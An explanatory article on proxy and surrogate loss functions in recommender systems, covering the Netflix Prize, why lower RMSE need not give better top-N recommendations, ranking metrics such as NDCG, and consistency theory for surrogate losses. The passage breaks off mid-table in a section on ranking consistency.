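# Proxy loss functions in supervised learning: why lower prediction error need not mean greater satisfaction

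## What is a supervised model trained to minimise?

In supervised learning, engineers build a predictor from examples whose answers they already have. They choose a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong each prediction is, and adjust the predictor to make the score as low as they can. The score is usually a stand-in for what they care about. For example, a company that trains a model to predict star ratings has little use for accurate ratings except as a way to help customers find things they will be glad they watched. A proxy loss function, in the broad sense, is a loss that engineers minimise because they can compute it, hoping that the result they care about will follow. The standard setting for the problem is the recommender system, a program that picks which films, songs or products to show each person.

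### Inputs, labels and loss

A model that predicts film ratings is trained on examples. Each example pairs an input (a user, a film and a date) with a label, the recorded value the model has to predict (such as four stars). The model is a formula that turns inputs into predictions, with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means searching for parameters that give a low loss.

A low loss on which cases, though? The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the ideal target as the risk, the loss one should expect on average over the whole population of cases:

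$$R[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}(f(X), Y)\right]$$

Here *f* is the model, *X* the input and *Y* the label. We can't compute this quantity because we don't have the whole population. The usual alternative is to minimise the average loss over the available examples, which is called the empirical risk. *Machine Learning* (2025) counts this approach among the core ideas of the theory.

A model can do very well on its training examples and badly on everything else. A lookup table that stores every known rating has a training loss of zero but cannot predict any others. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled examples, train the model on the rest, and score it on the held-out examples. This score helps estimate the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the risk and the empirical risk. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the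 data this way the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

For star ratings the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. Root mean squared error, or RMSE, averages the squared differences over *n* ratings and takes the square root, which puts the result back into units of stars:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{r}_i - r_i\right)^2}$$

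where $\hat{r}_i$ is the predicted rating and $r_i$ the actual one. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, offer a simple predictor to try it on. Say that the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, that *Titanic* tends to get half a star more than the average film, and that a critical user named Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average user. The prediction for Joe and *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. Suppose that Joe gives it 4, and add two more invented ratings:

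| Film | Predicted | Actual | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | 3.9 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Film B | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Film C | 4.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The squared errors add up to 3.26, their mean is about 1.087, and the square root of that mean, the RMSE, is 1.04. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's article about the Netflix Prize, loosely describes RMSE as the average error. That is near enough for most purposes, but the plain average of these three misses is 0.87. RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight, and Film B alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the total squared error.

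When a model cannot tell two viewers apart, squaring the error also makes the average of their ratings the single prediction with the lowest error. If one viewer gives a film five stars and the other gives it one, the best prediction for both is three, even though neither gave it that rating.

Most of the predictors in the entries that Koren and his teammates submitted used some form of matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In the training method that Koren and colleagues describe, the program goes through the known ratings, computes the error on each, and shifts both lists slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. With lists of one number each, say 1.0 for the user and 3.0 for the film, the prediction is 3. If the actual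 rating is 5, the error is 2, and a step size of 0.01 moves the two numbers to 1.06 and 3.02, which raises the prediction to 3.20. A penalty on large numbers, left out of this example, discourages the model from fitting accidents of the training data. The program repeats this process over all the ratings many times, and the only information it uses about Joe's evening is the number of stars he gave.

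### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD-rental company, offered a million dollars to any team that could predict film ratings with an RMSE at least 10% below that of its existing program, Cinematch. In the contest rules, Netflix (2006) said Cinematch's purpose was to predict whether someone would enjoy a film based on how much they had liked or disliked others.

The training data consisted of 100,480,507 ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 anonymous users gave to 17,770 films between October 1998 and December 2005. The dataset was large for its time, but Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, point out that a grid with a row for each user and a column for each film would be 98.8% empty. The ratings were also very unevenly spread. Almost half the users had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated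 film had three ratings.

Netflix also gave contestants 2,817,131 pairs of users and films without their ratings, and they had to predict the rating for every pair. It divided the pairs at random into two halves and did not disclose which pair belonged to which half. For each submission, it published the RMSE on one half, the quiz set, on a public leaderboard. It kept the RMSE on the other half, the test set, secret and used it to award the prize. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) explains that Netflix did this because a team that submitted often enough could learn about the quiz ratings from its own scores and climb the leaderboard without getting better at predicting ratings in general.

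The withheld ratings were harder to predict than the training ratings. A simple baseline that predicts each film's average rating for every user has an RMSE of 1.0104 on the training ratings and 1.0540 on the quiz set. Overfitting can explain hardly any of that difference, because the baseline has only one parameter per film and the average film has more than 5,000 ratings. The more likely cause is that Netflix chose the withheld ratings differently. They came from the end of each user's record, and Koren notes that people who rate few films made up a much larger share of them than of the training ratings.

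| Predictor | RMSE on quiz set | RMSE on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 | not given |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 |
| Target for the prize (10% below Cinematch) | 0.8563 | 0.8572 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos (winner) | 0.8554 | 0.8567 |
| The Ensemble (runner-up) | 0.8553 | 0.8567 |

Winning the prize took almost three years. A team from AT&T's research laboratory had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% after one year and, with a partner, by 9.46% after two. The winning entry came from BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, and improved on Cinematch by 10.06%. The Ensemble, another merger, submitted its entry twenty minutes later and led the public leaderboard by 0.0001. The two entries tied on the test set to the four decimal places that the rules allowed, so the earlier submission won. Netflix (2009) announced the award on 21 September 2009 and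 said that more than 40,000 teams had competed.

The winners of Netflix's million-dollar prize cut Cinematch's RMSE by a little under 0.1 stars. Netflix used two methods from the first year's winning entry in its service, but not the full blend of hundreds of models that won the final prize.

### Why a contest needs one number

Netflix wanted better recommendations for its members, but its engineer Amatriain explains in *Big & Personal* (2013) that the company needed a substitute goal that it could measure more easily. It settled on a proxy, the RMSE of predicted ratings. It is hard to see how else the contest could have worked. To compare thousands of recommenders by the pleasure they gave, Netflix would have had to let each one choose films for real customers, wait for the customers to watch them, find out how much they had enjoyed them, and repeat the process for every revision a team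 sent in. With predicted ratings, a computer could score any submission at once because the customers had already rated the films. Every team could be tested on the same ratings, and people without access to Netflix's customers could take part. With that much money at stake, the rules also had to define in advance exactly what would count as winning, down to the rounding.

Amatriain calls the result a simplification of the recommendation problem, but credits the "crisp problem definition" with getting so many teams to work on it. Both seem right. Much of the field now accepts the same trade-off. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm depends largely on whether it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark, a shared dataset with a fixed way of scoring. Hardt records critics' warnings about this, including Goodhart's law, the observation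 that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target.

### Two different things called a proxy

People use "proxy" for two substitutions that go wrong in different ways.

In one of them the label is right and only the loss changes. Suppose that Netflix had wanted to know just whether a user would give a film at least four stars. The obvious loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but it is hard to train on. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains that this loss is not convex, which makes finding its minimum intractable. Informally, a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no answers, so the number of mistakes doesn't show which direction is an improvement. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which can change even when the number of mistakes does not. A common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + ε), where ε is how far the model's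 score lies on the wrong side of the line between yes and no, and is negative when the score lies on the right side. The loss is 1.5 for a score half a unit on the wrong side and 0.5 for a score half a unit on the right side, and it reaches zero only when the score is at least a full unit on the right side. Since the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss, a model with a very low average hinge loss must also make few mistakes.

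The other substitution is in the label itself. Netflix had no record of how much its customers enjoyed their films, so it used the stars they gave as a proxy label for enjoyment. The winners' descriptions of this label are not quite consistent. Koren and colleagues treat ratings as customers' statements of their "level of satisfaction", while Koren, in a report from the same month, describes a scale from no interest in a film to strong interest. These differ because a customer can be very interested in a film and still be disappointed by it.

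The practical difference is whether an engineer can detect the failure from the data. With a surrogate loss, the data contain the right labels, so an engineer who suspects that the hinge loss has produced a poor model can count its wrong answers on held-out examples. With a proxy label such as star ratings, no calculation on the ratings alone will show that stars and enjoyment diverge, because the data don't record enjoyment. Collecting more ratings or training a larger model on them doesn't help, since this brings the predicted stars closer to the actual stars without changing the gap between stars and enjoyment.

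A proxy objective is made up of a loss and a label. In the Netflix Prize, the loss was squared error over all the withheld ratings, which stood in for success at choosing good films. The labels were star ratings, which stood in for enjoyment.

### Four places where the link can break

In the contest, a better recommender meant one with a lower RMSE. A blog post about the contest for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, ended with the question of whether such a recommender would make people happy. The answer is yes only if four conditions hold.

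1. From error to choice. A recommender shows each person a handful of films, while RMSE averages the errors over every rating in the test set. A model can lower that average by improving its predictions for films it would never show, and then its recommendations stay the same.

2. From past data to deployment. The records contain ratings only for the films that people chose to rate, under whatever system was recommending films to them at the time. A new model has to judge all the other films as well, and its errors on those do not appear in the test score.

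3. From label to satisfaction. A star rating is what somebody entered on a particular day, which may differ from how good they would judge the experience to have been, on reflection. A model that predicted every rating perfectly would reproduce that difference in full.

4. From a fixed world to one that reacts. The ratings in a test set stay the same whatever the model predicts, but viewers respond to what a working recommender shows them, and so do the people who make and sell films. Their responses then turn up in the data on which engineers train the next model.

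## Does a lower rating error give better recommendations?

Suppose a viewer wants to choose one film for the evening from a catalogue of 100. She would rate the best film 4.5 stars and the worst 1. Model X predicts her rating exactly for 99 of the films but predicts 5 stars for the worst one. The squared error for that film is 16, which averages to 0.16 over the catalogue, so the RMSE is 0.4, less than half that of the winning entry in the Netflix Prize. Model X still recommends the worst film, because that film has the highest predicted rating.

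Model Y predicts one star too many for every film. Its RMSE is 1.0, which is worse than Cinematch's, but it recommends the best film because adding a star to every prediction doesn't change their order. (It predicts 5.5 stars for that film, which is off the scale, but this matters only if the viewer sees the number.) Regret is a common measure of how bad a choice is. It equals the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. Model X has a regret of 3.5 stars and Model Y has none.

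### Errors that do and don't change the list

A program only needs to rank films to recommend them to one viewer, and many errors in predicted ratings don't change the ranking. In the *Titanic* example, a model that learns how critical Joe is has a lower RMSE. But it subtracts the same 0.3 stars from every film's predicted rating, so Joe gets the same recommendations as before.

These personal offsets make up a good part of what a rating model learns. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, give the offsets' standard deviation (a measure of spread) in the Netflix data as 0.41 stars. Suppose each user's offset were removed from the finished predictions of a model with an RMSE of 0.8870, a strong result in 2008. If the offsets are unrelated to the model's other errors, its RMSE would rise to roughly 0.98. The model would then be less accurate than Cinematch, when before it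 was much more accurate, but every user would still get the same list of recommendations.

RMSE also doesn't depend on which films the errors fall on. Suppose Model X had predicted 0 stars for a film worth 4, instead of 5 stars for a film worth 1. Its RMSE would still be 0.4, but it would recommend the best film. A recommender picks the films with the highest predictions, so viewers see the films it overrates and rarely the ones it underrates. They also see little of the list, although errors further down raise the RMSE just as much. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, report that a typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail.

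The example of the 100 films is contrived, since real models are somewhat wrong about every film, not perfect on 99 and very wrong on one. One would expect a model that has learned more about a viewer's taste to be better at both predicting her ratings and picking films for her. Koren tested this while the Netflix Prize was still running.

### Koren's test with five-star films

By 2008 the best results in the contest were less than 20% below the RMSE that anyone could get by predicting each film's average rating for everybody. Koren (2008), in *Factorization Meets the Neighborhood*, asked whether differences within such a narrow range could matter to a user. His test had three steps:

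1. He took all 384,573 five-star ratings in the validation set, a batch of ratings that Netflix had published along with the answers. He treated each one as a film that interested the user.
2. For each of these films he drew 1,000 other films at random, and had the model predict the user's rating for all 1,001.
3. He sorted the 1,001 films by predicted rating and noted how many of the random films came out above the five-star film.

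Some of the random films might also appeal to the user, but most probably would not, so a good recommender should put the five-star film near the top. Koren focused on the first 2% of the list. If a user will see only three films, it makes no difference whether a favourite is in the top 5% or the top 80%.

He compared five methods. One used each film's average rating. Two were neighbourhood methods, which estimate a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of similar films. The popular version uses correlations between films' ratings, and the improved version uses better weights. The last two were matrix factorisation and an integrated model that combines it with a neighbourhood method.

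| Method | RMSE | Chance of first place | Chance of a place in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film average | 1.053 | under 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Neighbourhood, correlations | 0.9406 | about 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Neighbourhood, improved | 0.9107 | about 0.043 | 0.107 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.9025 | about 0.043 | 0.115 |
| Integrated model | 0.8870 | 0.067 | 0.157 |

A random ordering would put the five-star film in the top three about three times in a thousand, so even ranking films by their average rating does far better than chance. The integrated model's RMSE is less than 2% lower than matrix factorisation's, but its chance of putting the film in the top three is more than a third higher. Koren wrote that the results encouraged and somewhat surprised him, and concluded that small improvements in RMSE bring significant improvements in the top few recommendations. He repeated the claim in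 a later chapter with Bell, citing this test.

The table supports him on the order of the methods, since none with a lower RMSE does worse. But RMSE is a poor guide to how much better a method is. Going from film averages to the correlation method accounts for two-thirds of the total drop in RMSE, but only a seventh of the gain in top-three places. Personal offsets probably explain much of this mismatch, because adjusting for them reduces the error without changing the order of films in a user's list. The correlation method adjusts for them and film averages don't. By the same rough arithmetic as before, this could account for about three-quarters of the difference in mean squared error between the two methods.

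### Precision, recall and the popularity list

Two years later, Koren co-authored a paper with a much less encouraging result. In *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010) point out that many commercial systems show customers "best bets" without the predicted ratings. They argue that researchers should therefore directly measure how well a system chooses the few items to show a user, a task called top-N recommendation, using measures such as precision and recall.

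To compute these, a researcher first hides some of the films that each user liked. The program then recommends N films to the user, and the researcher counts the hits, meaning the hidden films that appear in the list:

$$\text{precision@}N = \frac{\text{hits}}{N} \qquad \text{recall@}N = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{number of hidden films the user liked}}$$

If the researcher has hidden eight films and a list of ten contains two of them, precision is 0.2 and recall is 0.25. Longer lists tend to raise recall and lower precision. DaisyRec's *PureSVD* page gives benchmark results for one matrix factorisation method on a set of ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Lists of one film have a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.01. With lists of 50 films, precision falls to 0.19 and recall rises to 0.24.

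Neither measure depends on the predicted rating itself. If the best film is the hidden one and each model can recommend only one film, Model Y scores 1 on both measures and Model X scores 0. The procedure's weakness is that it counts a film the user never rated as a miss, even if she would have loved it.

Cremonesi and colleagues evaluated several leading algorithms and found that lowering RMSE often did not produce more accurate recommendation lists. Recommending the same popular films to everybody beat some common methods and came close to the sophisticated ones. They also presented new variants of two existing algorithms that significantly outperformed the rest at top-N recommendation, regardless of their RMSE.

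A small exercise makes the point even more starkly. *P4. Matrix Factorization*, a notebook for a university course, scores recommenders on a MovieLens dataset with 943 users:

| Method | RMSE | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (SVD) | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Popularity list | 2.51 | 0.189 |
| RP3Beta | 3.70 | 0.282 |

RP3Beta, which follows links between users and the films they have in common, has the highest RMSE but the best lists, while the method with the lowest RMSE has the worst lists. RP3Beta's scores are not on the star scale, so its enormous RMSE is a version of Model Y's error and doesn't measure how well it orders the films. These results come from teaching material on one small dataset and don't show that matrix factorisation is generally three times worse, but they do show that ranking methods by RMSE can completely reverse their order by list quality.

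### Why the results differ

The choice of methods is part of the explanation. All five of Koren's methods predict ratings. Among such methods, a more accurate model of a viewer's taste improves both the predictions and the order of the films, so the two tend to improve together. A popularity list doesn't predict ratings, and when the comparison includes methods like this, RMSE and the quality of the list are much less closely related.

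Koren's unpersonalised method was also a weak baseline. It ranked films by their average rating, whereas the "best sellers list" he likened it to would rank them by how many people chose them. If the Netflix film with only three ratings had received five stars each time, it would have gone to the top of his list for everyone. Judging by the 2010 results, a real popularity list would probably have done better, and the personalised methods' lead would have looked smaller.

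The choice of test films also affects the results. People rate popular films far more often than obscure ones, so most of the hidden favourites are popular, while films drawn at random from a large catalogue are mostly obscure. Suppose that 20 hits in a catalogue of 1,000 films receive 40% of all the five-star ratings. If a researcher hides five-star ratings at random, about 40% of them will be for those 20 films. A program that recommends the same 20 films to everybody then has a recall of about 0.4 without using any information about individual tastes. If the researcher leaves those films out of the test, its recall drops to zero. Cremonesi and colleagues found that a very small number of top items can skew the results in this way, and advised choosing the test set carefully so that it doesn't favour unpersonalised methods. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N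 Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) studies how such choices affect results for eight algorithms, using reviews from 24 categories of Amazon products. The choices include whether to score a method against a sample of irrelevant items, as Koren did, or against all of them.

I would be wrong to dismiss the popularity list as a quirk of the test, though.

Amatriain points out that, on average, a Netflix member is most likely to watch what most other members are watching. A program that recommends the hits will often be right, but it adds little for viewers who already know about them or have unusual tastes.

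The two results are therefore compatible. A lower RMSE improves recommendations when it comes from learning which films a viewer prefers, but not when it comes from learning how generous she is with stars. The RMSE alone doesn't show which has happened. It is a reasonable guide for comparing two versions of the same kind of model, but a bad one for comparing different kinds.

### What Netflix did with the winning models

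*Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012), a post by two Netflix engineers, describes what happened to two different entries. It was the source for a 2012 post on FlowingData, a data visualisation blog, which told the popular story that Netflix paid a million dollars for an algorithm and never used it. A reader corrected the story in the comments.

The entry that won the first annual prize was a blend of 107 algorithms, and the team reported more than 2,000 hours of work on it. Netflix took the two best algorithms from the blend, matrix factorisation (RMSE 0.8914) and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine (RMSE 0.8990). A weighted combination of the two reached 0.88. The contest code could handle 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the code could not adapt as members added new ones. Netflix's engineers fixed both problems and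 put the two algorithms into service.

Netflix also ran offline tests of some of the new methods in the million-dollar entry and decided that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. This is understandable, since the two-algorithm combination had already achieved about three-quarters of the winner's reduction in RMSE relative to Cinematch.

Amatriain and Basilico's other reason was that the business had changed since Netflix launched streaming in 2007. DVD customers chose carefully because exchanging a disc by post took more than a day, and Netflix learned nothing while they were watching. Streaming customers wanted something to watch immediately and could try several titles before settling on one, and Netflix could see whether they finished it. By 2012 its engineers had moved from predicting ratings to ranking titles by how likely a member was to play and enjoy them.

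This episode does not prove that a lower RMSE fails to improve recommendations, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The engineers reported that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort, a judgement they made when they were already working on something else. They did not report any test showing that members were no happier with recommendations from the full winning blend.

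Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that the contest had produced algorithms "that we use in production to predict ratings to this day". This is consistent with the 2012 post if they mean the components from the contest's first year. They also explain that Netflix by then displayed predicted ratings next to a title as "evidence", along with information such as the synopsis, cast and any awards, to help members decide whether it was right for them. Other algorithms chose and ordered the titles on the homepage. One of these, the Top N ranker, was meant to find the best few titles in the whole catalogue for each member, and Netflix judged it only on the top of its ranking.

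Predicted ratings could still play a part in the ranking itself. Amatriain gives a basic version of a ranking formula:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = w_1\, p(v) + w_2\, r(u, v) + b$$

Here *p*(*v*) is video *v*'s popularity, *r*(*u*, *v*) is user *u*'s predicted rating of it, and a learning algorithm sets the weights from examples of past behaviour. If every predicted rating is one star too high, every score rises by *w*₂ and the order stays the same. If the prediction is too high for only one video, that video moves up. Model X's error can therefore change the ranking, while Model Y's can't. Amatriain calls the formula a very basic baseline, and says that some of the further information Netflix added improved the ranking tremendously.

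### How researchers compare and train recommenders now

Researchers today mostly score recommenders on the lists they produce. RePlay's *02 models comparison*, an example from a software library for recommender systems, shows a typical procedure. It sorts a million MovieLens ratings by date, keeps the last 20% for testing, and asks each model for the ten most relevant films for each user. RMSE is not among the measures. The measures of accuracy include the hit rate, which is the share of users whose list contains at least one hit, and the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first hit is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is in second place, and so on. Another is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. In its simplest form, a hit in position *i* earns

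$$\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

points, and the researcher divides the total by the highest total possible. A hit in first place earns 1 point, one in second place 0.63 and one in tenth place 0.29, so mistakes at the top of the list cost the most.

The RePlay example counts every rating of three stars or more as positive, so a model that recommends films the user found passable can score as well as one that recommends her favourites. RMSE at least distinguishes between three stars and five.

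*Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) describes a new test collection built from the judgments of MovieLens users. The researchers used pooling, a technique from search engine research in which people judge the combined results of several systems. Finding out which films the participants would enjoy would have required them to watch hundreds of hours of film, so the researchers asked which unrated films they were interested in watching. This makes the test closer to the choice a viewer makes from a list, but a less direct measure of whether she is glad of that choice afterwards.

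Rating error still matters where people see or use the predicted rating itself. If a service displays predicted stars, Model Y would show users a misleading rating for every film. It would also trigger too many notifications in a service that alerts viewers only to new films it expects them to give at least four stars. But a low RMSE is neither necessary nor sufficient for putting a list in the right order. According to its help page, Netflix bases its recommendations partly on what members have watched, for how long, at what time of day and on what device.

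Training has moved in the same direction as testing. Engineers can't easily train on hits or NDCG directly, for the same reason that they can't train on a count of wrong answers. They can use a surrogate loss on pairs of films instead. Let *s*ᵢ be the model's score for a film that the user played and *s*ⱼ its score for one that she didn't. A common loss for the pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

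The training loss is 0.13 when the played film's score is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a star to both doesn't change it, and Model Y's error adds nothing to it.

Model X's error is hard to see when we count wrongly ordered pairs. The 100 films form 4,950 pairs, and Model X misorders only the 99 that include the worst film. It orders 98% of the pairs correctly but still recommends the worst film in the catalogue. Listwise methods, which compute the loss on a whole list at once, can give more weight to the top of the list.

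## When does a surrogate loss provably lead to the right choice?

Pairwise and listwise losses are surrogates for the quality of the list. Researchers have proved that minimizing some surrogates produces the best possible list, while minimizing others can produce a worse one even with unlimited data.

List quality, like a count of wrong answers, stays the same under most small changes in the parameters and jumps when two films swap places, so gradient methods have no slope to follow. *A Differentiable Ranking Metric Using Relaxed Sorting Operation for Top-K Recommender Systems* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation in which each place in the list holds a blend of films. More often, engineers choose a convex surrogate. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point.

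### Squared error and the average rating

The rule that the average rating has the lowest squared error has a short proof. Take one film and a group of viewers whom the model cannot tell apart. Let *Y* be the rating that one of them gives and μ the group's average. If the model predicts *c*, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c - Y)^2\right] = (c - \mu)^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \mu)^2\right]$$

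To see why, write *c* − *Y* as (*c* − μ) + (μ − *Y*) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because *Y* averages μ. The average of (μ − *Y*)² measures the spread of the ratings and doesn't depend on *c*, so the average squared error is lowest when *c* = μ. Statisticians call μ the conditional mean, the average label among cases with the same input.

A model with the lowest possible squared error on every film would therefore predict each film's average rating. Sorting by its predictions would put the film with the highest average on top, with no regret in average stars. This is consistent with the example of the 100 films, because Model X's error on the worst film was far above the minimum.

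But the mean rating may be the wrong quantity to predict. Suppose that film A gets one star or five with equal chance, and film B always gets 3.4 (on a scale that allows tenths). Their means are 3 and 3.4, so a perfect minimiser of squared error recommends B. A viewer who counts anything under four stars as a failure should choose A, because it succeeds half the time and B never does. More data wouldn't fix this, since it would only bring the predictions closer to 3 and 3.4.

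The engineer can fix this by changing what the model predicts. If she replaces ratings of at least four stars with 1 and all others with 0, the conditional mean becomes the probability of a great evening, which is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The same derivation works for any function of the label. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) studies which ranking tasks this approach can solve.

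### The guarantee for yes-or-no predictions

Suppose the model only has to predict whether a viewer will like a film. The label *y* is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the sign of the model's score *f*(*x*) is its prediction. The margin, α = *y f*(*x*), is positive when the prediction is right. A surrogate loss replaces the 0-or-1 loss with a function φ(α), such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − α) or the squared loss (1 − α)².

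Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that every model and every population of cases satisfy

$$\psi\left(R(f) - R^*\right) \le R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$$

Here *R*(*f*) is the model's share of wrong answers and *R*\* is the lowest share that any model could achieve. The right-hand side is the model's expected surrogate loss minus the lowest possible expected surrogate loss. The function ψ depends only on the choice of surrogate.

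| Surrogate φ(α) | ψ(θ), for θ from 0 to 1 | Most extra wrong answers if the surrogate is 0.01 above its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − α) | θ | 1 percentage point |
| Squared, (1 − α)² | θ² | 10 percentage points |
| Exponential, e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 14 percentage points |

The example of a single film shows where ψ comes from. Suppose viewers like it 70% of the time. Answering "yes" is wrong in 30% of cases and answering "no" in 70%, so answering "no" raises the error rate by 0.4. With squared loss, the best score is 0.4, which has an expected loss of 0.84. The best score that doesn't favour "yes" is 0, which has an expected loss of 1. Answering "no" therefore adds at least 0.16, or 0.4 squared, to the expected surrogate loss. With hinge loss, the two expected losses are 0.6 and 1, so answering "no" adds at least 0.4.

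A surrogate is classification-calibrated if choosing the less likely answer always keeps the expected surrogate loss above its minimum, whatever the film's chance of pleasing viewers, except at exactly 50%, where neither answer is better. For a calibrated surrogate, the inequality means that as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the share of wrong answers approaches the lowest possible level, which may still be high if viewers are unpredictable.

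A convex surrogate is calibrated if and only if it has a single, negative slope at a margin of zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2α) when the margin α is zero or less and e^(−α) when it is positive. This loss is convex and always falls as the margin grows, but its slope changes abruptly at zero, so it isn't calibrated. The best score is exactly zero both for a film that viewers like 40% of the time and for one that they like 60% of the time, so even a perfect minimiser could not tell the two films apart.

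### NDCG and the surrogates that suit it

A list involves more than one yes-or-no answer. The NDCG formula in the previous section treated every hit alike. The full version also takes account of how relevant each film is. If the film in position *k* has a relevance grade *y*ₖ, such as 0 to 3, then

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{2^{y_k} - 1}{\log_2(k+1)} \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{highest possible DCG}}$$

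The numerator is the film's gain. For films with grades 3, 2 and 0, the gains are 7, 3 and 0, and the best order has a DCG of 7 + 3 × 0.63 = 8.89. Swapping the last two films lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.96. Moving the irrelevant film to the top lowers it to 0.67.

Each film adds its gain times the weight of its position to DCG, so when the grades are uncertain, a list's expected DCG depends only on the films' expected gains and is highest when the films are sorted from highest expected gain to lowest. Minimizing squared error with the gain as the label leads to this order. Squared error is therefore consistent with DCG, meaning that DCG approaches its maximum as the surrogate approaches its minimum. The choice of label matters here too. If we use stars as grades, film A has an expected gain of 16 and film B has 9.6, so DCG puts A first, although B has the higher average rating.

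NDCG requires one more adjustment to the labels. Each gain must be divided by the highest possible DCG for that set of grades, as Calauzènes and Usunier list it. Suppose that two people use the same account equally often. One would give *Alien* a grade of 3 and *Brazil* a 2, while the other would give them 0 and 1. *Alien* has the higher expected gain, 3.5 against 2, so DCG puts it first. NDCG divides the first person's gains by 8.89 and the second person's by 1, their highest possible DCGs. The expected values become 0.39 for *Alien* and 0.67 for *Brazil*, which reverses the order. Training on raw gains therefore gives a surrogate that is consistent for DCG but not for NDCG.

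Softmax loss is a popular alternative. It turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the film that the user played:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

*NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to use softmax loss: an earlier proof shows that it is consistent with DCG, and it limits how bad NDCG can be. The second is easy to check when there is one relevant film. If that film is in position *r*, *r* films, including itself, have scores at least as high as its own, so its softmax probability is at most 1/*r*. Its NDCG is 1/log₂(*r* + 1), which is never less than 1/*r* and so never less than that probability. A low softmax loss means the probability is high, so NDCG must be high too.

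The reverse need not hold. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *PSL* that softmax loss in effect replaces a count of the films ranked above the played one with a sum of exponentials. They find that the best setting of its scale parameter is usually below 0.2 in practice. At 0.2, a film that scores 0.5 higher than the played one counts as about 12 films instead of one. If the user would have liked that film but never saw it, training still pushes its score down strongly. Their alternatives replace the exponential with functions that grow more slowly.

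Softmax loss is also slow to compute, because each example requires a sum over the whole catalogue. Pu and colleagues (2025) approximate it with weighted squared losses, which they prove are also consistent with DCG. They report much faster training and rankings at least as good as softmax's. In *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) compare the wider family, assuming yes-or-no labels. Sampled softmax, which uses only some of the films the user didn't play, becomes consistent only as the sample grows. Hierarchical softmax, which arranges the catalogue as a tree to save time, isn't consistent.

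Two other members, sparsemax and entmax, are consistent but give many low-scoring films a probability of exactly zero. Changes in those films' scores have no effect on the loss, so the films provide no training signal. Consistency concerns the minimum of the loss and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

*Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) covers data that arrive one case at a time and includes a surrogate for NDCG from the same broad family.

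### Where convex surrogates fail

The pair loss from the previous section can fail even with unlimited data. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, study training data made up of preferences between items. They measure a ranking by the total weight of the preferences it contradicts. Suppose that viewers make 20 comparisons among three films:

| Preference | Times recorded |
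|---|---|
| *Alien* over *Brazil* | 2 |
| *Brazil* over *Casablanca* | 1 |
| *Alien* over *Casablanca* | 10 |
| *Casablanca* over *Alien* | 7 |

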